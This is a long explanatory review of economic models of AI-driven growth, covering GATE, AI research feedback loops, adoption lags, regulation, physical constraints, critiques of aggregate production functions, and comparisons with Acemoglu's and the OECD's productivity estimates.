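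The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period found no clear benefit to engineers who used AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point, compounded. They would have had to be at least ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger.

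Staff probably overestimate their own productivity, and labour is only one input to research. If salaries make up about a third of research costs, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, a fourfold gain in labour productivity adds only about 3% per point to total research effort. However, the 9% figure is an average over the whole period. If productivity doubled during the last four of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

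The threshold also depends on the estimate of software progress. The table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and uses several published estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to R&D | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
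| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The sixfold estimate comes from the index itself, so it is arguably the most consistent choice, and it puts the threshold almost exactly at the observed 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. If effort had grown tenfold a year while software efficiency tripled, each point would have to add about 32%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate *a* without asking staff. They measure the value of a more capable AI researcher by how many more copies of the existing one would be worth the same, then multiply that by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Earlier work implies that one index point is worth 15 to 30% more copies, so running AI would have to take at least half of a laboratory's research budget to reach the 15% threshold. No laboratory publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July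 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could have started near zero.

### Where the loop can stall

Even a loop that passes the threshold can weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program with two necessary parts, each taking half the computing time, where AI can improve only one. If AI makes that part 100 times faster, the whole program still runs less than twice as fast. They call the result a growth spurt, a period of rapid progress that ends unless AI learns to improve the other part too. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

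Human judgement may be another bottleneck. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. AI companies also report that their models beat people on optimisation problems that people had 8 to 40 hours to solve, but do badly on complex debugging. A computer can easily check answers to optimisation problems, so success on them may be weak evidence of ability in research where a good answer is hard to recognise.

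Some algorithmic gains may depend on data and large training runs, so limits on either could also slow progress. More digital researchers could help collect data, but they can't enlarge a training run without more chips.

### Loops through chips and the wider economy

A software feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still be part of a larger loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one industry also makes researchers in other industries more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

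Two kinds of research are enough to show how they reinforce each other. Better software and better chips both raise the number of digital researchers. If spending stays constant, companies replace old chips quickly, and AI's contribution to research is proportional to the share of it that AI does, growth accelerates when:

(AI's share of software research × software returns) + (AI's share of chip research × chip returns) > 1

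If software returns are 0.9, progress slows when AI fully automates software research but nothing else. If AI also does 5% of chip research, where returns are 5.2, that adds 0.26 and brings the total to 1.16. This is above 1, so progress accelerates. With GATE's discounted returns, the same shares total only 0.53, and progress slows.

In their own simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation spreads quickly enough. Because the simulation begins with software research fully automated, the result is consistent with the finding that today's feedback loop is too weak. It also shows that a modest amount of automation outside software could matter a great deal.

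The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are rough judgements, published before the mathematical work they relied on. The order is plausible, because building more factories doesn't require new ideas. In their review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

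Cunningham and colleagues include the loop through output in their equations but leave estimating its strength for future work. As a rough estimate from their figures, today's research loop contributes about 0.56 of the 1 that the condition requires. If compute takes two thirds of research spending and data plays no part, the output loop could contribute the remaining 0.44 only if each index point raised output by about 4%. At that rate, the world economy would have grown by 87% over the same 16 points, but it grew far less.

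A single company may be closer to using AI to speed up its own improvement. The revenue of AI laboratories has roughly tripled each year, which is more than enough if better models caused most of the increase and chip prices stayed the same. But chip prices would probably rise if all the laboratories expanded at once, and investors have funded much of their spending so far.

### Is GATE too conservative?

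GATE includes the loop through output, in which better software raises output and the planner can then spend more on research. It omits the direct software loop, in which better software puts more digital researchers to work on software. Growth in GATE can still accelerate with software returns of 0.44, because digital workers keep getting cheaper.

Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers consider GATE far too conservative for this reason. They agree that the model can't produce a software-only explosion in the usual sense, because software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by something like 1,000%. The money discount explains much of this. A 100-fold improvement in a year requires software to grow about 6.6 times as fast as at the start of the simulation. With λ at 0.14, that takes about 700,000 times the initial research spending,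 or more than 30 times GWP, even without ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 0.4, it takes about 110 times the initial spending, or roughly $550 billion a year.

The same critics object that GATE leaves out productivity growth from technology outside AI. Steady growth of 1% a year would make little difference to a simulated economy that already grows at 23%. The effect could be much larger if AI also did general research, as the results of Davidson and colleagues suggest. But adding the historical productivity trend to GATE could count some gains twice, because Jones and Tonetti trace most of that trend in the US to machines taking over new tasks, which GATE already models for AI.

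Adding a software loop to GATE would create a different problem. GATE measures AI's ability only by effective compute, so better algorithms help with every kind of work equally. Software that reached GATE's default ceiling would multiply effective compute by 10,000, enough to automate about 60% of all tasks, including physical ones, once new automation has begun. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to be narrow, at least in the near term, with AI improving rapidly at mathematics, programming and its own algorithms and much more slowly at other work. To represent this uneven progress, a version of GATE with a software loop would need separate measures of AI's ability at different kinds of work.

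## What happens when adoption lags, regulation and physical limits are left out?

Better AI raises output only once people use it. In GATE, AI starts doing a task without delay once it is able to and the planner finds it worth the compute. Davidson's model is similar, although he allowed for slow adoption when he adjusted its results by judgement.

*GATE* acknowledges that its model has no rules that keep AI out of occupations such as law, though users can imitate some policies by capping the size of training runs or taxing chips. It also acknowledges leaving out the work of collecting training data. This omission may make automation arrive too early in the simulations, especially for tasks that AI would have to learn through physical trials.

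After an AI system becomes able to do a task, four things can delay a rise in output. Firms have to start using the system, and then reorganise their work around it. In some occupations, governments have to permit it. Companies also have to build the robots, data centres and power supplies it needs. These delays can overlap, so the total delay may be shorter than their sum.

### Spreading a fivefold gain over time

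New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. A common equation for this is the logistic curve:

share of firms using AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−kt))

Here t is the number of years since half of all firms were using AI (negative before then), and k sets the speed of adoption. Adoption takes 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms, so k is 0.44 if the rise takes ten years.

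Suppose each firm using AI produces five times as much as before, while the other firms' output stays the same. If all firms start out the same size, total output is 1 + 4 × the share of firms using AI, relative to its starting level. In the fastest year of a ten-year rollout, the share rises from 26% to 36% and output grows by 18%, from 2.06 to 2.43 times its starting level. If the rollout takes only two years, the share rises from 13% to 57% in the fastest year, and output grows by 117%.

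The table also includes a 100-fold gain, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* for AI that does 90% of all tasks in unlimited quantity when ρ is −1.

| Years for adoption to go from 10% to 90% | Peak yearly growth, fivefold gain | Peak yearly growth, 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117% | 469% |
| 5 | 39% | 104% |
| 10 | 18% | 43% |
| 20 | 9% | 20% |
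| 40 | 4% | 9% |

These figures exclude ordinary growth of about 3% a year. The fivefold gain produces explosive growth only if adoption goes from 10% to 90% in less than about six years. With a ten-year rollout, growth cannot exceed 55% a year, however large the gain, because output never grows faster than the number of firms using AI.

The example holds the gain per firm fixed, but AI would keep improving during a ten-year rollout, which could raise the peak. A slow rollout would also weaken the feedback loop between output and compute.

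### How quickly firms start using AI

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived sooner. This lag ends when a technology is first used in a country, so it excludes the time the technology then took to spread from firm to firm.

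The best current evidence on AI adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used to produce goods or services. It now asks about AI used in any business function, so the older figures are not comparable with newer ones, as a Federal Reserve (2026) note explains.

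On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A logistic curve through those two points takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% and reaches 90% in 2033. This is close to the ten-year case in the table, but eleven months of data are a weak basis for a nine-year curve. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI.

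Firms have mostly forecast their own AI use well. TechInformed reports a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study in which just over 20% of firms expected, in late 2025, to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the months up to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI six months later. Actual use had risen above that range by early October, so adoption may be running slightly ahead of plan.

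A count of firms understates how much of the economy uses AI, because large firms adopt it sooner. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the survey by firm size and finds an AI adoption rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

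Adoption is higher still among individual workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of them used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Depending on the measure, the economy could be a fifth or two fifths of the way along its adoption curve.

### Reorganising the work

Using a technology is much easier than reorganising a business around it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed how long that reorganisation took with electricity. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a single large electric motor kept the same layout and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in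 the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to spread through high-stakes work. Their newsletter's guide to AI as Normal Technology describes four stages, each with its own speed limit: better models, useful products, users learning new habits, and changes in organisations and laws. For example, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models until GPT-5 began to select the right model automatically, nearly a year after the first came out.

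Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that better AI cannot remove these barriers. The claim is more convincing for laws and organisations than for products, since in the GPT-5 example a developer removed a barrier with better software.

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, because official figures mostly do not count staff training or process redesign as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the investment pays off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve. After adjusting for such investment related to computer hardware and software, they put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure. A new technology may therefore raise productivity sooner than official figures show.

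Recent surveys suggest that most firms have yet to reorganise around AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

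Goldman Sachs found an even wider gap between use and integration among 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners chose to join a business course, so they are probably keener on new tools than most. If output depends on integration, even this group is still at an early stage of adoption.

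AI could also need less reorganisation than electricity did. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, GATE's co-developer Tamay Besiroglu says that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere. He argues that AI that can do anything a person can do could take over many tasks at once with few changes. That may be true of the AI he describes, but today's systems do parts of jobs, so firms still have to decide who does the rest.

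### Legal permission

Some work requires a licence or official approval. Clancy's examples include licensed professions such as medicine, law, accounting, engineering and plumbing, along with clinical trials for drugs and clearance for autonomous aircraft. He expects governments to update these rules for advanced AI eventually, but only through slow democratic processes.

Erdil and Besiroglu write that regulation could slow AI's economic effects by restricting large training runs, barring AI from certain activities, or using copyright law to limit training data. They think governments could enforce limits on runs above roughly 10^27 FLOP for some time, because such runs need so much equipment.

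Limits on training would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Besiroglu estimates that its cost falls about 60% a year, and at that rate a $100 million run would cost about $10,000 after ten years. Limits on use may last longer because, for example, an inspector can check whether a licensed doctor signed a prescription however cheap the AI has become.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would hold growth back for decades, because the economic and military gains from AI would be so large. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, and think nuclear power is a worse comparison because countries had less to gain from it. They also point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both out anyway, and the government repealed the bans. But those bans were meant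 to stop foreigners from getting the technology, so they are weaker evidence about whether a government can restrict the use of AI in its own hospitals and courts.

A few permissive countries could be enough to speed up world growth. Suppose that countries producing a tenth of world output let AI do everything and double their output every year, while output in the rest of the world stays constant. World growth would be 10% in the first year, 18% in the second and 31% in the third. This assumes that the fast-growing countries do not depend on slower ones for materials, chips or customers.

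### Robots, power and construction

Physical work needs a machine as well as a model. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000. For an economy in which AI can do all work, they give the formula:

growth ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and c is the cost of one digital worker in dollars. If a digital worker costs $15,000, the economy has to save 20% of its output to grow at 30% a year. They note that this leaves out robots, and that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every digital worker needed such a robot, c would be $115,000 and the economy would have to save 83%.

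At the world's saving rate of about 27%, the formula gives 30% growth only if a digital worker costs less than about $23,000, which leaves about $8,000 for a robot body. These figures are rough, and the $8,000 limit may be too strict, because many tasks need no robot and a robot that works day and night could replace several people. But the formula also ignores wear, and wear makes 30% growth harder to reach. A model like GATE that gives robots no price leaves out what could be most of the cost of automating physical work.

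Electricity is another constraint. Nvidia's H100 chip roughly matches the estimate of the brain's computation behind the $15,000 figure. It draws about 700 watts, or around 1 kilowatt with its server and cooling. Running one chip for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers would take 3.6 terawatts, about as much electricity as the world generates today. Chips and software ten times more efficient would cut this to a tenth. World electricity generation normally grows only a few percent a year, so the pace of AI growth would depend heavily on such efficiency gains.

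The ultimate limits on energy and land are much further away. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold before either limit matters, and that this leaves room for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. At 30% a year, output would grow 100-fold in about 17.5 years, so 20 years is slightly too long, but their conclusion that energy and land would not stop a fast transition still holds.

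The speed of construction is a nearer-term limit. In a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said compute capacity was the company's main constraint. Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave, described difficulty finding electricians and plumbers to build data centres. Both companies benefit when investors believe compute is scarce, but a shortage of skilled tradespeople is a plausible limit because training them takes years.

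GATE accounts for some of these limits through the rising cost of adding chips quickly. *GATE* acknowledges that this may not fully capture limits on electricity supply and advanced chip manufacturing. The formula lets the planner build faster by spending more, but spending more does not always speed up planning permission or an environmental review for a data centre, so an approval queue behaves more like a fixed delay.

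Erdil and Besiroglu work out how such a delay would affect growth. If investment takes time to turn into machines, growth falls to:

(η/2) × (√(1 + 4g/η) − 1)

Here g is growth without the delay and 1/η is the typical delay in years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the effect small compared with the uncertainty in their other inputs. But a three-year construction delay would reduce growth from 30% to 19%, which is no longer explosive. The same delay would reduce growth from 100% to 43%, which is still explosive, so construction delays matter most when growth would otherwise be only just explosive.

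### Obstacles that delay growth and obstacles that cap it

Some obstacles make the gains from AI arrive later, and others limit how large those gains can ever be. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and estimate how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth. They give these estimates as ranges:

| Objection | Main effect | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Delay, or a cap if rules are permanent | 10–33% |
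| Scarce land, energy or capital | Cap or delay | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | Delay | 10–33% |
| AI too unreliable to trust with some tasks | Cap until developers fix it | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Hides growth | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | Slower growth | 1–10% |
| Preference for human work | Cap | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | General reason for doubt | 1–10% |
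| Laws of physics | Cap | 1–10% |

If the objections were independent and each had the probability at the midpoint of its range, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be only about 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%) if AI can do most or all human work. They justify the higher figure by arguing that the obstacles share causes. For example, very capable AI would help people overcome most of them at once. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on how strongly the obstacles are correlated.

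A moderate cap on output and a moderate delay in adoption can together prevent explosive growth even if neither would do so alone. In one pessimistic case, people insist on human work for a quarter of all tasks and ρ is −2, so output can rise only eightfold. Growth still averages more than 30% a year if that rise takes less than about eight years. But if each firm's output rises eightfold along the ten-year adoption curve, growth peaks at 23%.

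Erdil and Besiroglu reply to the slow-automation objection by arguing that automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. If AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks every year, with ρ at −1, the first point adds 2% to output, while the point that reduces human work from 10% to 9% of tasks adds 23%. Growth could therefore become very fast even after a long delay, provided that AI eventually does nearly all tasks.

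Clancy doubts that AI will get through the remaining tasks so smoothly. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", each too small to stop growth by itself. For example, crops take time to grow, and a robot may have to learn a job at the pace of a human apprentice because the data appear no faster. Industries without such obstacles could advance very quickly, but Baumol's cost disease would shrink their share of GDP. He put the probability of explosive growth at 10–20%, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. Both estimates assume AI that can do most or all human work, and explosive growth here means at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more.

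Besiroglu thinks many of the delays would shrink once AI did far more research. For example, engineers could test dozens of rocket designs at once instead of waiting for each launch before planning the next. He says a material shortage would matter only if the material were vital and hard to replace, and its supply almost impossible to expand. Clancy calls many of these replies speculative and thinks most combinations of answers do not lead to explosive growth.

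### Whether large gains remove the obstacles

Besiroglu argues more broadly that obstacles give people an incentive to remove them. If robots are the bottleneck, manufacturing becomes relatively expensive and investors put money into robots. If a law holds back an enormous gain, people have a strong reason to change it or get round it. His review with Erdil uses the same reasoning.

Clancy agrees that investors respond to bottlenecks, but he says they always have. Americans are far richer than they were a century ago and spend much more on research, so the reward for automating the remaining work has grown, yet growth per person has stayed at around 2% a year. Besiroglu answers that past automation depended on human engineers, while AI improves with computing power, which grows with investment. Clancy also finds the argument about regulation circular. The pressure to change the rules is strong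 only if AI is already very productive, and the rules and other bottlenecks may prevent it from becoming so.

Large benefits do not always lead to adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* cites air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. No airline can replace the system by itself. A factory owner can buy robots without anyone else's agreement, so investor pressure should bring change much faster in factories than in hospitals, courts or power grids, where many organisations have to change together.

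## Can one production function describe an economy transformed by AI?

Modellers could add an adoption lag or a construction delay to GATE without changing its basic equation. Some economists doubt the equation itself, because it describes the whole world with one production function and keeps the same form whether AI does 10% of tasks or all of them.

Using one production function for an economy transformed by AI requires three strong assumptions. In GATE, the set of tasks never changes, and the tasks differ only in how hard they are for AI. The substitution parameter, ρ, is the same for every pair of tasks in every year. All output is a single good, Y, which the planner can divide freely between consumption and investment, so a 100-fold rise in world output has an exact meaning. Davidson's model also has a fixed list of tasks and constant substitution parameters.

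### Adding up machines

In 1953, the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson complained that students learn to write output as a function of capital and labour without asking what units capital is measured in. Lorries and looms have no common physical unit, so economists add up their money values. But those values depend on the interest rate, because machines take time to build and someone has to finance the work in the meantime.

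Robinson and her allies in Cambridge, England, argued about this for over a decade with economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, retell the example with which Paul Samuelson, on the American side, conceded the point in 1966. There are two ways to make a product. Method A needs 2 units of labour two periods before the sale and 6 at the time of sale. Method B needs 7 units one period before. Including interest, the costs in units of the wage are:

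| Interest rate per period | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 75% | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| 150% | 18.5 | 17.5 |

Method A is cheaper only when the interest rate is between 50% and 100%. As the rate rises, companies switch from B to A and then back to B, so the value of capital per worker does not move steadily in one direction. A production function with diminishing returns to capital requires it to.

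The example shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common. Its interest rates look absurd today but would look less so in an economy with explosive growth. When consumption per person grows at 20% a year, GATE's planner requires a 34% yearly return, which compounds to about 80% over two years.

Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, proved a theorem in 1965 about when different companies' machines can be added up into a single quantity of capital. In the theorem, companies make the same product with their own machines and share a pool of workers. Their machines can be added up only if every company has the same production function, apart from differences in how efficient its machines are. In their survey of this literature, *Aggregation in Production Functions* (2003), Felipe and Fisher call the aggregation problems "insurmountable".

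Baqaee and Farhi extend the result to any group of inputs, including different kinds of labour. Economists can merge a group into one quantity only if each input outside the group can substitute equally easily for every member. GATE merges all labour tasks into one total before combining it with ordinary capital, so it assumes that machines and buildings can replace a surgeon's work as easily as a warehouse worker's.

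The choice of production function matters less when changes are small. A function that gives each input the right share of income also gives the right effect of a small increase in that input, and errors appear only as the increase gets larger. A simple function can therefore work well for an economy growing at 3% a year and fail when one input grows 1,000-fold.

### An elasticity that moves with spending

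A constant ρ has a similar problem. Baqaee and Farhi show that even if each industry has a constant elasticity of substitution, the whole economy usually does not. With two inputs, capital and labour, the economy's elasticity is:

σ = [ Σ λ_i × θ_i × ω_i × (1 − ω_i) + θ_D × Σ λ_i × (ω_i − Λ)² ] / [ Λ × (1 − Λ) ]

Here λ_i is sector i's share of spending, ω_i is capital's share of the sector's income, and Λ is capital's share of income in the whole economy. θ_i is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour within the sector, and θ_D measures how easily buyers replace one sector's product with another's. The formula is a weighted average of these elasticities, and the weights depend on where people spend their money.

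An example economy has two sectors, digital services and care. Capital earns 80% of the income in digital services and 20% in care, and θ_D is 0.5. Capital replaces labour fairly easily in digital services (an elasticity of 0.9) but not in care (0.3). If AI makes digital services cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, as in Baumol's cost disease. The middle column shows the result, and the last column shows it with the two sectors' elasticities swapped. Capital's share of income within each sector stays fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

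| Share of spending on digital services | σ if capital replaces labour more easily in digital services | σ if it does so more easily in care |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.83 |

An economist who measured σ at the start would get 0.56 in both cases. A modeller who chose ρ to match, as GATE's developers did with estimates of this kind, would calculate that with half of all tasks automated, the labour total could reach at most 4.9 times its starting level. The final values of σ give ceilings of 2.9 times in one case and more than 50 times in the other. σ changes only because the pattern of spending changes, while the technology within each sector stays the same.

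The economy's elasticity is certain to stay constant if all the elasticities within it are equal, but industries differ too much to meet that condition. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020), a study of wages and labour shares in OECD countries, also finds that aggregate elasticities generally differ from those within sectors.

### Changing work and new tasks

In his review for Epoch AI, Golub raised the same doubt on technological grounds. He called the constant ρ a significant limitation because the way people and AI complement each other will change as AI improves. For example, AI may first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work, and later supervise or replace them. He cited a 2025 paper by Ide and Talamàs on such changes. He didn't recommend adding them to GATE, but he thought many of its qualitative predictions "might be fragile" if ρ changed over time or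 differed greatly between parts of the economy.

In GATE, complementarity exists only between tasks. Within an automated task, the model adds digital workers to human ones, so a lawyer who checks an AI's draft counts as one more worker doing the same job. The lawyer and the AI cannot make each other's work more valuable unless the model treats checking as a separate task.

Letting ρ change from year to year would also require a rule for comparing output between years. In the earlier example with legal drafting and plumbing, ten times as much drafting raised the total 1.8-fold when σ was 0.5. If σ then fell to 0.3 while people and AI kept doing the same work, the equation would give only a 1.3-fold increase. Output would appear to drop by a quarter because a parameter had changed.

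Golub also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. Suppose AI does 80% of tasks, and new work that only people can do then replaces a quarter of those automated tasks, so AI's share falls to 60%. At GATE's default ρ, if people move freely between tasks, the ceiling on the labour total falls from 59 to about 10. This comparison leaves out any extra value of the new work, though people would have little reason to take it up if it had none. AI may also learn the new tasks quickly.

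Golub's view that "digital workers" are really ideas combined with specialised physical capital relates to the capital controversy. GATE counts chips separately from other capital, which avoids combining data centres and tractors in one capital stock, K. But robots, power lines and houses would all still be part of the same K.

The developers concede most of this. *GATE* describes labour accumulation as a metaphor, chosen partly for simplicity and partly to emphasise that AI could eventually do every task. Its developers expect other ways of modelling AI to give similar predictions. They accept that human and AI work will probably complement each other in richer ways that change over time, and that new tasks might prevent full automation. They left new tasks out because including them is computationally difficult and the model is not mainly about labour markets.

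### What 30% growth would measure

Growth in GWP is hard to measure when some prices collapse. Suppose people buy 50 units of computing and 50 units of care, each at $1 a unit. Ten years later, they buy 2,000 units of computing at one cent each and the same 50 units of care at $1. Total spending has fallen from $100 to $70, but people have 40 times as much computing and no less care. The growth of output depends on which prices a statistician uses to add the two up:

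| Prices used | Growth over ten years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Prices at the start | 20.5 times | 35% |
| Prices at the end | 1.4 times | 3% |
| Prices updated continuously | 4.2 times | 15% |

The same economy grows explosively in the first row and at an ordinary rate in the second, which economists call the index-number problem. Statistical agencies reduce this problem by updating prices often and multiplying the small changes together, as in the last row, which assumes a constant elasticity between the two goods. GATE's Y resembles this measure because the production function weights each task by its current importance.

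Updating prices does not solve the problem if people's tastes differ or change as they get richer. In this example, a household that buys only care gains nothing, while one that buys only computing becomes 40 times richer. Baqaee and Farhi point out that in such cases there may be no single quantity of final output, so an aggregate production function may not exist. People who became 100 times richer would surely not buy 100 times as much food. *GATE* acknowledges that its simple treatment of demand leaves out such income effects.

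New goods are harder still, because they have no earlier price for comparison. Statisticians can include a product only once it is on sale, so they miss the gain from its invention and sometimes much of its early fall in price. Suppose people used to pay $200 for a tax return that AI now prepares for free. Real output is unchanged if statisticians treat the free return as the same service at a lower price, but it falls if they stop counting the return. Problems like these could keep explosive growth from showing up in official statistics, one of the obstacles Erdil and Besiroglu considered.

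By GATE's own measure of welfare, growth of 30% a year would also bring smaller gains each year as consumption rises. In its formula, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks so quickly that even unlimited consumption has a finite value. If consumption grows as fast as output, a year of 30% growth from today's level brings about 11% of the greatest possible gain. After consumption has risen tenfold, another year of 30% growth brings only about 4% of that same total.

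### The case for a simple function

Robinson's side won the argument about capital, but economists kept using aggregate production functions. Baqaee and Farhi attribute this to the old rule that "you need a model to beat a model". The critics had no workable replacement, and the simple function needed only one or two numbers, such as the labour share and σ.

Supporters of a single production function can also cite how well simple functions have fitted past growth, but Felipe and McCombie argue in *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change* that this fit is a tautology. National accounts record output as the sum of wages and profits. If profits are a steady third of the total, that sum can be rewritten algebraically as a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of one third on capital and a technology term that captures the growth of wages and profit rates. The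 function would fit even if no such relationship between machines, workers and output existed.

Felipe and McCombie's argument weakens the historical defence of GATE in particular. GATE gives a fixed 65% of income to the labour total, but automation moves that income from people to the owners of chips. This has never happened across a whole economy, so a good fit to the twentieth century is a weak test of the model.

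Some of Baqaee and Farhi's results support GATE's design. A group of industries behaves like a single producer if it sells one product to everyone else and nobody outside the group buys its intermediate goods. An AI industry that sold only digital labour would meet this condition, however complex the trade among its chip designers, data centres and software teams. GATE's separate module for AI development is therefore a reasonable simplification, although the condition doesn't hold exactly because chips are also used for other purposes, such as video games and weather forecasting.

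Baqaee and Farhi think economists no longer have an excuse for avoiding detailed models, because data and computing power are now plentiful. They use their method to study how equipment affects the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, in a model of the United States with many industries that trade with each other. Applying the method to AI would be much harder. Their formulas need elasticities for each industry, and those for AI and robots would have to be estimated from automation that has mostly not happened yet. The formulas also describe how an economy responds near its current state, so a modeller would have to recalculate them many times along a path of 100-fold growth.

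A smaller step would be to separate physical from cognitive tasks and give each group its own elasticity and computing requirements. GATE's developers considered the distinction important but left it out because nobody has good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of how robots would carry them out. Golub defended publishing the simple version because explicit equations give economists "a starting point to argue about".

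## Why do models of AI and growth give such different answers?

GATE projects growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu also models AI as taking over tasks, but expects it to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly productivity growth. Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about AI, investment and research.

### The estimates side by side

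Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different inputs, and also ask what would happen if AI matched earlier technologies such as electricity. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate the gains for each of 65 US industries and add them up. They work at the OECD, so theirs is the nearest thing to an official estimate. A policy brief on related work, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, compares countries under slow, medium and fast adoption.

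Two other papers assume far more capable AI. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy's transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the long-run state of an economy with AGI, but gives no dates or calibrated growth rate.

| Estimate | Horizon | Output measured | Work AI takes on | Result |
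|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | TFP | 4.6% of GDP | adds 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, same formula | 10 years | TFP | 30% of GDP | adds 0.68 points a year (range 0.07–1.24) |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | 10 years | Productivity | not specified | adds 0.8–1.3 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 10 years | US TFP | varies by industry | adds up to 0.9 points a year |
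| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* | not stated in its abstract | Labour productivity | varies by country | adds 0.4–1.3 points a year in the US and UK, 0.2–0.8 in Italy and Japan |
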